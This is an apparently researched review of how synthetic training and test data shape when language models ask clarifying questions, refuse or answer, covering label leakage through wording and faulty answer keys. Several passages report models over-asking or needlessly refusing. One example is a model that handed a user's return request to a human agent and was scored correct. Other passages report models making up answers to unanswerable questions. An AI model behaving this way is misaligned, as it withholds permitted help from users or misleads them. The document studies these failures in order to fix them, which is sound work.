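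Models can learn to refuse too much or too little, depending on how they are trained. In *GRACE* (2026), a study of answering from retrieved documents, a model trained to refuse got 96.6% of unanswerable questions right but struggled with answerable ones. Another model, trained with a reward that did not account for missing evidence, made up answers.

### Learning to ask, and when to stop

A model can refuse correctly in one turn, but a clarifying question is useful only if the user's reply leads to a better answer. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which is used to train and test models on asking such questions. A language model takes an ordinary question with a known answer, removes important details or makes them vague, and lists what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain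 becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The assistant then has up to three turns. A judge model plays the user, reveals only the details the assistant asks for, and grades the final answer.

The list of removed details makes it possible to reward each turn:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
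| Before the last | Asks about some of the details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with these rewards and also fine-tuned it on dialogues from the same pipeline. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, to check its wider abilities.

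| Model | Correct answers | Answered only after obtaining every detail | Asked a redundant question | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 0.526 |
| Fine-tuned | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% | 0.247 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 0.606 |

This is the clearest advantage for reinforcement learning in any of these experiments. Fine-tuning taught the model to ask but halved its HealthBench score. The same judge gave the rewards and graded the tests, which calls for some caution, but a different judge also ranked the trained model well above the original on AskBench. The 7B model's 93.6% on ordinary medical exam questions is also suspiciously close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%.

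The 3.0% figure for redundant questions underestimates over-asking because every AskBench request in this test lacks something. A separate test, IN3, includes tasks that are already clear. The original model answered all of these without asking a question, but the trained model did so for only 62.5%. There may have been only eight clear tasks, since every published rate for them is a multiple of one eighth. If so, the trained model may have asked an unnecessary question in three of them.

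The change is still in the direction one would expect from the training. The model practised only on requests with details removed, so asking first was always right. Read literally, the reward formula gives −2.0 for any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied every detail, while the penalty for a pointless question is only 0.8. Adding complete requests, and rewarding the model for answering them at once, would be an obvious remedy.

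Reinforcement learning can also produce models that ask too little. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which object a speaker meant, sometimes by asking two or three questions. A fine-tuned model asked the right number of questions in 89.1% of the dialogues that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. A model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, did so in only 64.7% and 34.2%. In one training run with another method, the model stopped asking second questions partway through and ended up asking only one question in 84% of the dialogues that needed more.

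The simulated user's patience during training may also affect how much a model asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares models that had to ask a fixed number of questions with the same models when they could choose how many to ask. When it could choose, a model trained with a patient user got answers to 1.9 fewer questions, and one trained with an impatient user got answers to 4.8 fewer. Both stopped before they had recovered all the missing information. Training with an impatient user can therefore discourage over-asking, but may leave the assistant without details it needs.

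One way to avoid both faults is to reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for asking when the request is ambiguous and another for the information that the question brings in. With only the information reward, the model asked useful questions but too seldom. With only the reward for asking, it asked in more of the cases that needed it, but its questions were less productive.

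## Does the wording give the label away?

A model can score well on synthetic data without checking whether a request is complete. If the generator words incomplete requests differently from complete ones, the model can learn to ask a clarifying question whenever it sees that wording. A test made with the same generator won't expose the problem, because its requests differ in the same way. This is stylistic leakage, where an example's wording, length or format reveals its label without the reasoning the example is meant to teach.

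No published study appears to have measured how much the wording of synthetic under-specified and unanswerable requests gives away their labels. Researchers have carefully measured this kind of leakage in another language task, and there are signs of it in tool-calling data.

### How a label gets its own wording

Examples with different labels are usually written under different instructions. In When2Call's test set, people wrote the complete requests, while Mixtral rewrote some of them to make the incomplete ones and wrote the unanswerable ones from scratch. Ross and colleagues' prompt for the unanswerable requests requires one complete sentence with a question mark and, where applicable, specific numbers, but their rewriting prompt has none of these rules. If Mixtral follows its instructions, a command such as "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March" can't be labelled unanswerable, so a model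 could rule out that label from the punctuation alone.

An invented example shows how much one phrase can reveal. Suppose a generator writes "a specific date" in 30% of incomplete requests and 1% of complete ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Then

*P*(incomplete | phrase) = (0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97

A request with the phrase is incomplete with 97% probability, whatever the tool requires.

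Most incomplete requests don't contain the phrase "a specific date", so a model that relied on it alone would label 64.5% of all requests correctly. But a generator may produce several such phrases. If there were five, each as common as the first and independent of the others, 83% of incomplete requests would contain at least one, compared with 5% of complete requests. A model that relied only on these five phrases would label 89% of all requests correctly.

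People booking a table rarely write "a specific date". A model that relies on such phrases to spot missing details may make up a party size when a user types "Book the Anchor on 14 March", which contains none of them. It may also ask a needless question when someone writes, "I need a specific date, 14 March, for four people at the Anchor."

### Leakage measured in sentence pairs

The best controlled evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three more: one definitely true, one possibly true, and one definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and collected 133,629 training pairs from each.

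They then trained partial-input baselines, which are classifiers shown only part of each example to test whether that part gives the label away. These classifiers saw only the second sentence of each pair. The correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, so if the second sentence didn't give the label away, they should do little better than guessing among three labels. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on sentences written by crowdworkers and 86% to 96% on those written by the models.

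The models had a few stock ways of writing each kind of caption. Given "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote the false caption "Two women are swimming in a pool". It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in the training data it generated. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often, and 99% of its captions containing the capitalised word "There" were true. A simple classifier that could use only ten words scored over 60% on each model's data, but on the crowdworkers' data it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

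Wrong labels did not cause this leakage. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers'. GPT-4's captions still leaked the most, so confirming that labels are correct does not show whether the wording gives them away.

Each model wrote all three captions from one shared set of instructions, so separate prompts for each label did not cause the giveaway wording either. Asking a model to write for a given label was enough to produce it. Some of the giveaway words came from the instructions. For instance, "Someone" and "catch" marked Llama's captions that might be true, and both words appear in the prompt's example of such a caption.

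An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), includes a table showing how a classifier trained on one writer's captions performed on another's.

| Classifier trained on captions by | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
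| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Captions from different language models evidently share some patterns, since a classifier trained on one model's captions scored 68% to 81% on another's. The same classifiers scored only 51% to 65% on captions written by people. A model trained on requests from one generator could therefore do well on requests from another, partly because of shared wording, but do worse on requests from real users.

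It is unclear how closely these figures apply to incomplete requests. The captions were unfiltered output from models released in 2023. A generator that deletes one detail from an existing request also has less opportunity to use stock phrases than one that writes a new sentence. The comparison is closer for unanswerable requests that the generator writes from scratch.

### Signs of leakage in tool-calling data

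Mixtral seems to have written phrases like "a specific date" before When2Call's prompt banned them. Ross and colleagues inspected the data using a checklist of errors they had seen in early versions, which includes vague values and statements that a value is missing.

They found neither fault in a sample of 50 incomplete requests from the final version. But a sample of that size has about a one in five chance of missing a phrase that appears in 3% of incomplete requests. If complete requests never contain the phrase, a model can label any request that does as incomplete from the wording alone.

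The same inspection found that 4 of 50 unanswerable questions (8%) referred to something nobody had mentioned. An invented example is "What time does the concert finish?" as a user's first message. The fault arose because Mixtral wrote these questions without an earlier conversation to refer to. It gives the label away only if it is rarer in the other kinds of request, and Ross and colleagues didn't check those for it.

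The assistant's replies provide a much clearer case. *ToolHACE* (2026) introduces a dataset for training detectors of errors in tool-based replies. One type of error, labelled "missing tool", apparently covers replies in which the assistant offers to do something it has no tool for. In both the original training and test sets, 99.0% of these examples ended with "Would you like...". A detector could have found nearly all of them from that phrase, without checking which tools were available, and still have scored very well on the test set.

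Reply length also revealed two other types of error in that dataset. Replies with unsupported additions were systematically longer than correct ones, and replies that left out part of a tool's result were shorter.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) show how little information a classifier may need. They did not give it the question, and they described each answer in 14 datasets by six features: the number of negative words, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length, and how varied its words are. None of these features indicates whether an answer is true.

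The measure here is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen example from one group above a randomly chosen example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the AUC was 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On MedHallu, which pairs reference conclusions in medicine with wrong answers written by a model, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710 there, so the answers also differed in other ways.

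Such faults spread when researchers reuse data. HaluBench, a later test, contains 14,900 examples, 10,000 of them taken directly from HaluEval QA. The six features predict the labels of those 10,000 with an AUC of 0.971.

In MedHallu, one label always goes with model-written text. When2Call's test set has a similar weakness, since people wrote the complete requests and Mixtral wrote or rewrote all the others. A model that could recognise Mixtral's style could use it as a cue not to call the tool.

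### Did models learn When2Call's phrasing?

Ross and colleagues suspected that training on When2Call taught their models to prefer particular phrases. The preference-trained 4B model scored 51.0 on the multiple-choice test, but 64.3 when it wrote its own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them. The researchers attribute the gap to the model having become sensitive to the exact wording of questions and refusals, so it sometimes gave the right option a low probability because of how it was phrased.

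The published scores offer mixed support for this. The fine-tuned 4B model had also learned from When2Call's replies, but its score rose only from 48.1 to 48.6.

The two kinds of score may also not be comparable, since only the multiple-choice score appears to include the zero for direct answers. If so, comparing them requires multiplying the multiple-choice scores by 4/3.

| Model | Multiple choice, as published | Multiple choice, without the zero | Own replies, sorted by GPT-4 Turbo |
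|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 29.7 | 39.6 | 27.9 |
| 4B fine-tuned | 48.1 | 64.1 | 48.6 |
| 4B preference-trained | 51.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| 8B baseline | 31.9 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| 8B fine-tuned | 49.4 | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| 8B preference-trained | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

With this correction, every model does worse when it writes its own replies. The 4B baseline, which never trained on When2Call, loses 12 points, while the preference-trained 4B model loses 4. The jump from 51.0 to 64.3 may therefore come mostly from how the scores were averaged, so it is weak evidence that the model learned particular phrases.

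The concern is still reasonable because Mixtral wrote both the training replies and the test options from the same prompts, so familiar wording could affect a trained model's choice in either direction. Ross and colleagues recommend letting models trained on the data write their own replies, which avoids this problem.

### Hiding the tool specification

A direct test of whether the requests leak the label would be to train a new classifier to predict it from the request alone, without the tool specification or any earlier dialogue. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test on a synthetic tool-calling dataset with under-specified or unanswerable requests. This is surprising, because the test takes little compute and needs no new data.

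Researchers in question answering have run similar tests for longer. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a document answered it. They used three datasets of human-written questions: Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches; TyDi QA, which has questions by native speakers of 11 languages; and SQuAD 2.0, the reading test that includes unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers.

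| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | Question only | Question and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The question alone helped predict the label in every dataset, so human writers leave clues too. But some of these clues are legitimate and useful for a system to learn. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions examples that both classifiers had labelled correctly, and found that 32% were obviously too vague or not valid questions. Others asked for lists, such as the "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which a single paragraph seldom answers.

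The same would be true of tool calls. Almost any booking system needs more than "Book a table", so a classifier could reasonably label that request incomplete without seeing the tool. A score above chance would not by itself prove leakage. Researchers would also have to check what the classifier relied on, because a missing date is a legitimate clue but the phrase "a certain date" probably isn't.

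### Can a classifier tell synthetic data from real data?

*When to Ask, When to Answer* includes a related test on dialogues in which a model has to work out which object a shopper means. Few of the real dialogues needed several questions, so the researchers made 18,600 more. They kept the wording of real ambiguous dialogues and changed only the list of objects the shopper could mean and which one was right.

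They then trained a simple classifier, using single words and pairs of adjacent words, to distinguish synthetic dialogues from real ones. Among dialogues that needed the same number of questions, its AUC was 0.59 to 0.63. As a control, they trained the classifier to separate two random halves of the real dialogues, which gave an AUC of 0.50 to 0.57. It was therefore only slightly better at telling synthetic dialogues from real ones than at telling the two real halves apart.

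The remaining difference came partly from longer lists of objects and vaguer requests. Only 35% of the synthetic requests named a type, colour or pattern, compared with 53% of the real ones. When the researchers didn't match the dialogues by the number of questions needed, the AUC rose to 0.70, against 0.52 for the control.

The result is reassuring for this method, but it shows little about text written by a language model, because no model wrote any of the conversations. The test also measures whether a dialogue looks synthetic rather than whether its wording reveals its label. Here, any sign that a dialogue is synthetic also hints that it needs a question, because every synthetic dialogue does, while two thirds of the real training dialogues don't.

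A model trained on these dialogues has a much easier clue to whether it should ask, though, because the list contains only one object when the shopper's meaning is clear. After fine-tuning on just 150 real dialogues, a model made this decision with an F1 of 0.973, and with the full training data it made no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the list gives the decision away. Their more informative results concern what the model asks and when it stops.

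### Why passing the test isn't enough

A dataset could still contain giveaways even if a request-only classifier did no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence in a pair, so that the two words together revealed the label. The code words A and B, in that order, meant that the second sentence followed from the first, A and F meant a contradiction, and A and D meant neither. Other combinations worked the same way, so no code word indicated a label by itself.

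On the most extreme version of this data, a classifier that sees only one of the sentences can't do better than chance, but one that sees both can label every pair correctly by looking up the two code words, without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues also found a natural example in SNLI. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, such as "camera" or "train", raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples previously considered hard. A person could not work out the relation between the sentences from that noun, so the classifier must have used a pattern in the data.

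Tool-calling data could have a similar pattern in how the request's wording overlaps with the tool specification. Mixtral was given the specification when it wrote When2Call's unanswerable questions, but not when it rewrote complete requests to remove a detail. The unanswerable questions may therefore borrow more words from the specification. A classifier given only the request or only the specification couldn't detect this overlap, but the model being trained is given both.

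Reading a sample of examples is unlikely to reveal such a pattern either. Feng and colleagues point out that people judge examples one at a time, while these patterns are visible only across the whole dataset.

### Keeping the request and changing the answer

Another test keeps the wording the same but changes the right behaviour. For example, a researcher could edit the specification of `book_table` so that party size is optional and defaults to two.

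| Request | Party size in the specification | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March." | Required | Ask how many people are coming |
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March." | Optional, two by default | Call the tool |

A model that has learned only the wording will respond the same way in both cases. If models get credit only for handling both correctly, one that always asks or always calls the tool will score zero. But the default has to be plausible. A careful assistant might still ask how many people are coming, because a table for two would be too small for a larger group.

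The equivalent test for an unanswerable request, such as "Cancel my table at the Anchor", adds the missing tool.

Both tests use minimal pairs, in which only the detail that decides the label differs. The difference can also be in the request or problem itself. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes linguistic puzzles unanswerable by deleting one of the examples needed to solve each puzzle, so every unanswerable puzzle has a solvable counterpart that is otherwise identical. The nearly identical requests that Crouse and colleagues generate for tool dialogues are also close to minimal pairs.

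Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B separately on two versions of the payphone problem with nearly identical wording. Training on the version with the opening rate missing raised overall accuracy, on answerable and unanswerable questions together, from 66.9% to 86.6%. After training on the version that included the rate, accuracy was 66.1%. Since the wording was nearly the same, the missing fact must account for most of the difference.

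But an unrelated, solvable arithmetic problem raised accuracy to 74.3%, so a smaller gain is possible even when nothing is missing. Li and Gu's method also uses only one problem and no labels, so there are no labels for the wording to give away. Their result shows that a model can learn from a missing fact, but not that it would do so if thousands of labelled examples offered an easier clue.

### Testing on data from another source

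Researchers can also train a model on one generator's examples and test it on another's. A large drop in performance would suggest that the model had learned patterns specific to the first generator. But a small drop would be less informative, because Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers transferred fairly well between language models. Requests written by people are a better test.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that classifiers for detecting unanswerable questions can depend heavily on their training data. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of two language models reading a question and a passage. The classifiers recognised about 87% of the unanswerable questions when tested on new questions from the same dataset, but this fell by an average of 30.2% on other datasets.

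A simpler detector from Lavi and colleagues transferred better to other datasets, where its performance fell by only 7.4%. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then measured how far each new question's activations lay in that direction.

The larger drop suggests that the classifiers had learned peculiarities of each dataset. Those peculiarities may not be in the wording, because the datasets also differ in how their questions became unanswerable. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, but in two of the other datasets, researchers replaced the right passage with a similar one that lacked the answer. The classifiers also transferred better to MuSiQue, one of the four datasets, than the simpler detector did.

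### Removing the giveaways

Banning phrases, as Ross and colleagues did, works only for phrases that someone has noticed. Namjoo and colleagues' more systematic method repeatedly removes the answer pairs that contribute most to the pattern their classifier uses. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. But it also reduced the dataset from 790 pairs to 476, and the method addresses only the six features they chose to measure.

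Feng and colleagues describe how this approach can fall short. SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, used wrong answers that had fooled a set of simple classifiers, including some given only part of the input. A stronger model given the full input still solved the test easily.

Another approach is to use the same wording with more than one label. *ToolHACE* replaced the "Would you like..." endings in the "missing tool" examples with other phrases of similar meaning. It then added the same kinds of phrase to correct replies and gave the assistants in those replies the tools to do what they offered, so a detector has to check whether the assistant has a suitable tool.

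Deleting a required detail to make a request incomplete always shortens it, so length can reveal the label even in a careful minimal pair. If the generator also deleted optional details, such as the seating preference in a booking, some shortened requests would still be complete. A model would then have to use the tool specification to determine whether to ask for more information.

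## How often is the answer key wrong?

A dataset with no giveaway wording can still label the wrong behaviour as correct. Researchers who checked samples of unanswerable and under-specified requests written by language models found fault rates from zero to a third. Most of the samples were small, and expert reviewers didn't always agree on what counted as a fault.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Request | What the dataset records | Why that is wrong |
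|---|---|---|---|
| The "missing" value can be inferred or has a default | "Book the Anchor for me and my wife on 14 March." | Ask for the party size | The party is two |
| The deleted detail was never needed | "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March." (The generator deleted "on the terrace".) | Ask where to sit | Seating is optional |
| The "impossible" request can be fulfilled | "Move my table for four at the Anchor from 14 to 15 March." (The tools are `book_table` and `cancel_booking`.) | Decline | The assistant can book the new date and cancel the old one |
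| A refusal also asks a question | "Cancel my table at the Anchor." (The only tool is `book_table`.) | As the right refusal: "I can't cancel tables. What name is the booking under?" | No name would make cancelling possible |
| A supposedly wrong answer is partly right | "How long is the wait at the Anchor tonight?" | As a wrong answer: "Longer than usual, since it's Saturday." | It is vague but probably true |
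| A supposedly complete request is vague | "Book the Anchor for a few of us on 14 March." | Call the tool with a party size of four | The user never said four |

Several of these errors appear in BFCL. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how well language models check tool calls, includes a request for all of Adriel's internship experiences. The tool has a parameter for the name of the experience, which the user doesn't give. The correct call uses the default, "Not specified", because the user wants every internship. A generator that treated the experience name as missing would produce a needless question.

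Researchers also disagree about whether asking is the only right response to a missing value. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, uses an LLM judge to score BFCL's missing-parameter dialogues. The judge is instructed to accept a clarifying question, a reasonable default, a correct inference from the context, or an explanation of what is missing. A dataset that accepts only questions would mark some of these replies wrong.

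*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) looks for "impossible" requests that models fulfil anyway. Some BFCL dialogues withhold a function that the assistant needs, and each has a twin in which nothing is missing. The study replays a model's tool calls in BFCL's simulated environment. If they leave the system in the same state as the intended call does in the twin, the model has found a workaround, and an answer key that required it to decline was wrong. The study also lists 27 "compound" turns, in which the user apparently wants several things done and the missing value or function affects only some of them. The best reply to such a request may be to do the unaffected parts and ask about the rest.

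### When2Call's audit

Ross and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind of text that Mixtral wrote for When2Call, using their checklist of faults from early versions.

| Text checked | Faults in 50 | Nature of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a missing detail | 0 | |
| Unanswerable requests | 9 | 4 refer to something nobody mentioned, 3 are partly answerable without a tool, 2 use vague terms instead of specific values |
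| Follow-up questions | 3 | All 3 ask the user to confirm a value already given |
| "Unable to answer" replies | 0 | |
| Direct answers, which always count as wrong | 0 | |

The paper puts the share of good requests at 92% in its limitations section but 82% in its appendix, and the share of good replies at 94% in both. None of these figures matches the counts in its table, which shows faults in 9 of 100 requests (91% good) and 3 of 150 replies (98% good). The 82% and 94% are probably the rates for the worst category of each, since 9 faults in 50 requests would give 82% and 3 in 50 replies would give 94%.

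The answer key is probably right for most of the nine faulty requests. A request that is vague or refers to an unmentioned concert is badly written, but an assistant with no suitable tool should still decline it. The key is doubtful only for the three requests (6% of the sample) that an assistant could partly answer from its own knowledge.

The checklist also omits two faults in the replies that Ross and colleagues describe in the same appendix, so the zeros in the last two rows don't rule them out. Some of Mixtral's refusals contained a follow-up question, and some of its direct answers, which When2Call treats as wrong, were partly right. In the paper's example, a user wants a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and the direct answer is that the trees will grow a moderate amount.

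Nor did the audit cover the complete requests or the tool calls stored with them, which Ross and colleagues took from BFCL.

### What a sample of 50 can show

If a fraction *p* of the requests in a dataset are faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 50, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The usual way to put this is that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. For When2Call's 1,062 test requests with a missing detail, that would be up to 62 wrong answer keys, and for the 2,000 in its training set up to 116. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3/*n*.)

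The other counts are just as uncertain. A count of 9 faults in 50 has a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 31%, and a count of 3 in 50 has an interval of about 1% to 17%. To show that a fault affects fewer than 1% of requests, a reviewer would have to read about 300 requests without finding it.

The size of the sample affects precision much more than the share of the dataset it covers. Ross and colleagues describe their samples as about 10% of the data, though 50 requests are only 4% to 5% of each synthetic category in the published test set. If the dataset were a hundred times larger, 50 requests would still give nearly the same precision. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault, and a larger sample won't reveal a kind of fault that isn't on the checklist.

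### Five ways to break a maths problem

Song and colleagues ran a larger check on the altered mathematics problems in their reinforcement learning experiments. Their generator, OpenAI's o3-mini, could make a problem unanswerable in five ways.

| Method | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | A sponsored 5-kilometre run becomes a race of unstated length |
| Make key information ambiguous | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
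| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine that makes 30 cans every 30 minutes now makes them every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something unrelated | Three children share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has |
| Delete the question | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" becomes "How?" |

The model chose the method that suited the problem. It then had to try to solve the altered problem and, if it succeeded, change the problem again. If no method worked well, it could reply "I can't". Song and colleagues added this option because some changes are too obvious, such as setting a clock problem at "25:15 o'clock".

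All five methods use "I don't know" as the answer key. That is reasonable for the problem about a machine that makes cans every 0 minutes. But the problem about the run is under-specified rather than unanswerable, so a helpful assistant would ask how long the race is.

Many of the original problems came from mathematics olympiads and similar competitions, so crowdworkers could not reliably judge whether the altered versions were solvable. Two authors reviewed 300 random samples instead. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often left a problem solvable or made it unsolvable in a trivial way.

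The paper doesn't explain exactly how the 300 samples led to these percentages. The figures would fit if o3-mini declined to alter 17 of the 300 problems and got 246 of the other 283 right, since that is 86.93% and Song and colleagues' test set has 246 verified problems.

One published example shows how debatable these judgements can be. The original problem asks for the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15. The altered version states that the hands form an angle, then asks, "What is the previous angle?" Song and colleagues count this as unanswerable because the problem describes no previous angle. Many readers would take "the previous angle" to mean the one just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees.

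The training problems probably contain similar errors, because Song and colleagues don't describe checking them individually. When altered problems made up 10% of the training data, there were about 4,000 of them, so if 13% were faulty, roughly 520 would be. Some of these would only be too obviously unanswerable, but others would still have a correct answer, and the model would be rewarded for saying "I don't know" instead of giving it.

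### When the experts disagree

Song and colleagues measured how far their two reviewers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If both reviewers accept most problems, they will often agree even when they judge at random. Kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of problems on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Song and colleagues report 0.519, which researchers usually call moderate.

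If each reviewer accepted 87% of the problems, a kappa of 0.519 implies that they disagreed on about 11%. They would have agreed by chance on 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, and the kappa raises that to about 89%. If the kappa covers both generators' problems together, of which the reviewers accepted about 77%, they disagreed on about 17%.

Either way, the disagreement is about as large as the 13% error rate. On the first assumption, the error rate is about 8% if a problem counts as faulty only when both reviewers rejected it, and about 18% if one rejection is enough. Song and colleagues settled the disagreements by discussion to reach a single figure, but two other experts could have settled them differently.

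An error rate therefore depends on the reviewers' standard as well as on the dataset. A strict reviewer might reject the clock problem because a sensible reader can solve it, while a lenient one might accept it because the wording is odd enough to justify "I don't know". More reviewers would give a better estimate of how people judge such a problem on average, but the problem would still be open to dispute. It may be better to drop these problems or accept more than one reply to them.

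An example comes from another task, turning questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026), which presents a method for finding errors in tests of this task, cites two audits of the development set of BIRD, a popular test. One found 106 errors, or 6.91%. The other, done by hand, found 768, or 50.1%. Both percentages imply a total of about 1,530 questions, so the audits apparently covered the same set, but the second found about seven times as many errors.

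Reviewers' verdicts also depend on what they are shown. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, had DeepSeek R1 remove either a premise or the question from mathematics problems and check that the results were incomplete. Three PhD students then reviewed 128 of the problems that had passed and disagreed with R1 on only five. But they also saw the original problem, the reason it was now incomplete, and R1's analysis, so they already knew what was missing. A stricter test would be to give reviewers only the altered problem and ask them to solve it. Also, over a third of the test problems had their question removed, which makes them easy to recognise as incomplete.

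### Requests that were supposed to be complete

Generators also make the opposite mistake and write unanswerable questions when asked for answerable ones. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and told them to write a question that had only that answer. They then examined 30 questions that each of three models had written for answers such as "178 people". Among the questions that didn't lead to the required answer, 30% to nearly 60% were unanswerable, depending on the model, and GPT-4 had the highest share.

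The most common faults in the questions were missing information and false premises. For the answer "178 people", GPT-4 asked how many individuals had attended "the annual community festival last year", without naming the festival. Claude 3 Opus asked how old the tortoise Jonathan was when he died in 2022, though he was still alive.

These models are long out of date, and the percentages apply only to the questions that failed. But some makers of tool-calling data still use generators for a similar task. Crouse and colleagues' generator, for instance, also works backwards, from tool calls to a request. A generator given a party size of four may write a request that says only "for a few of us", which leaves out the exact number.

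### Re-audits of tool-calling tests

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent re-audit. Three experts read complete records of models attempting 496 tasks from four tool-calling tests and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%), including 40 of the 200 from BFCL.

One of the 92 cases clearly has a wrong answer key. A user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the model answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls, but it failed the test because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the flights the user had just cancelled.

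In another case, a model passed a test by needlessly refusing a request. The user wanted to return two orders, but the model transferred the user to a human agent without processing the returns. This counted as correct because the answer key required the database to stay unchanged.

The 18.5% figure covers more than wrong answer keys. It also includes mistakes by LLM judges and correct answer keys that the scoring software applied too rigidly, for example by failing a model over punctuation. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many of the 92 cases came from the answer key. Their method could also miss some wrong keys, because it detects an error only if the error changes the verdict on the one model they ran on each test.

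*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a more direct review of the answer keys in ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling conversations. GPT-5 flagged keys that seemed wrong, and a human reviewer accepted, rejected or edited each suggested correction. Sometimes the fault was in the conversation rather than the key. Neither review gives a separate error rate for requests where the model should ask or decline.

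Careful checking is also slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts spent 89 hours in total, or nearly 11 minutes per task. At that pace, checking all 6,000 training examples in When2Call would take over 1,000 hours, though a single request and reply should be quicker to judge than a long series of tool calls.

### Labels guaranteed by construction

Some datasets need much less checking because a program builds each problem in a way that guarantees its label. The guarantee holds because a problem must lack a detail it needs if two different situations both fit it but give different answers.

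One of Song and colleagues' altered problems passes this test. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem stated that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that fact, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased, so the altered problem has no single answer.

*TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates problems for which two such situations always exist. A program assigns prices to several foods and links them in a tree, so that each price follows from the one before. Fixed templates turn the links into sentences. In one example, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. An egg therefore costs $8 and the sandwich $11.

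To make the problem unanswerable, the program deletes one link on the path to the food in the question, such as the sentence connecting eggs to burgers. The sandwich could still cost $11 with eggs at $8, but it could also cost $14 with eggs at $9. Deleting a link makes every problem unanswerable. If the deletion cuts off a group of *k* foods, only *k* − 1 equations connect them, so at least one price is free to vary. Each equation depends on the prices of two foods, so changing one price changes all the others in the group, including the one in the question.

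When labels are this certain, a model's mistakes aren't due to errors in the answer key. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o solved 84% of the answerable versions but made up an answer to 61% of the unanswerable ones.

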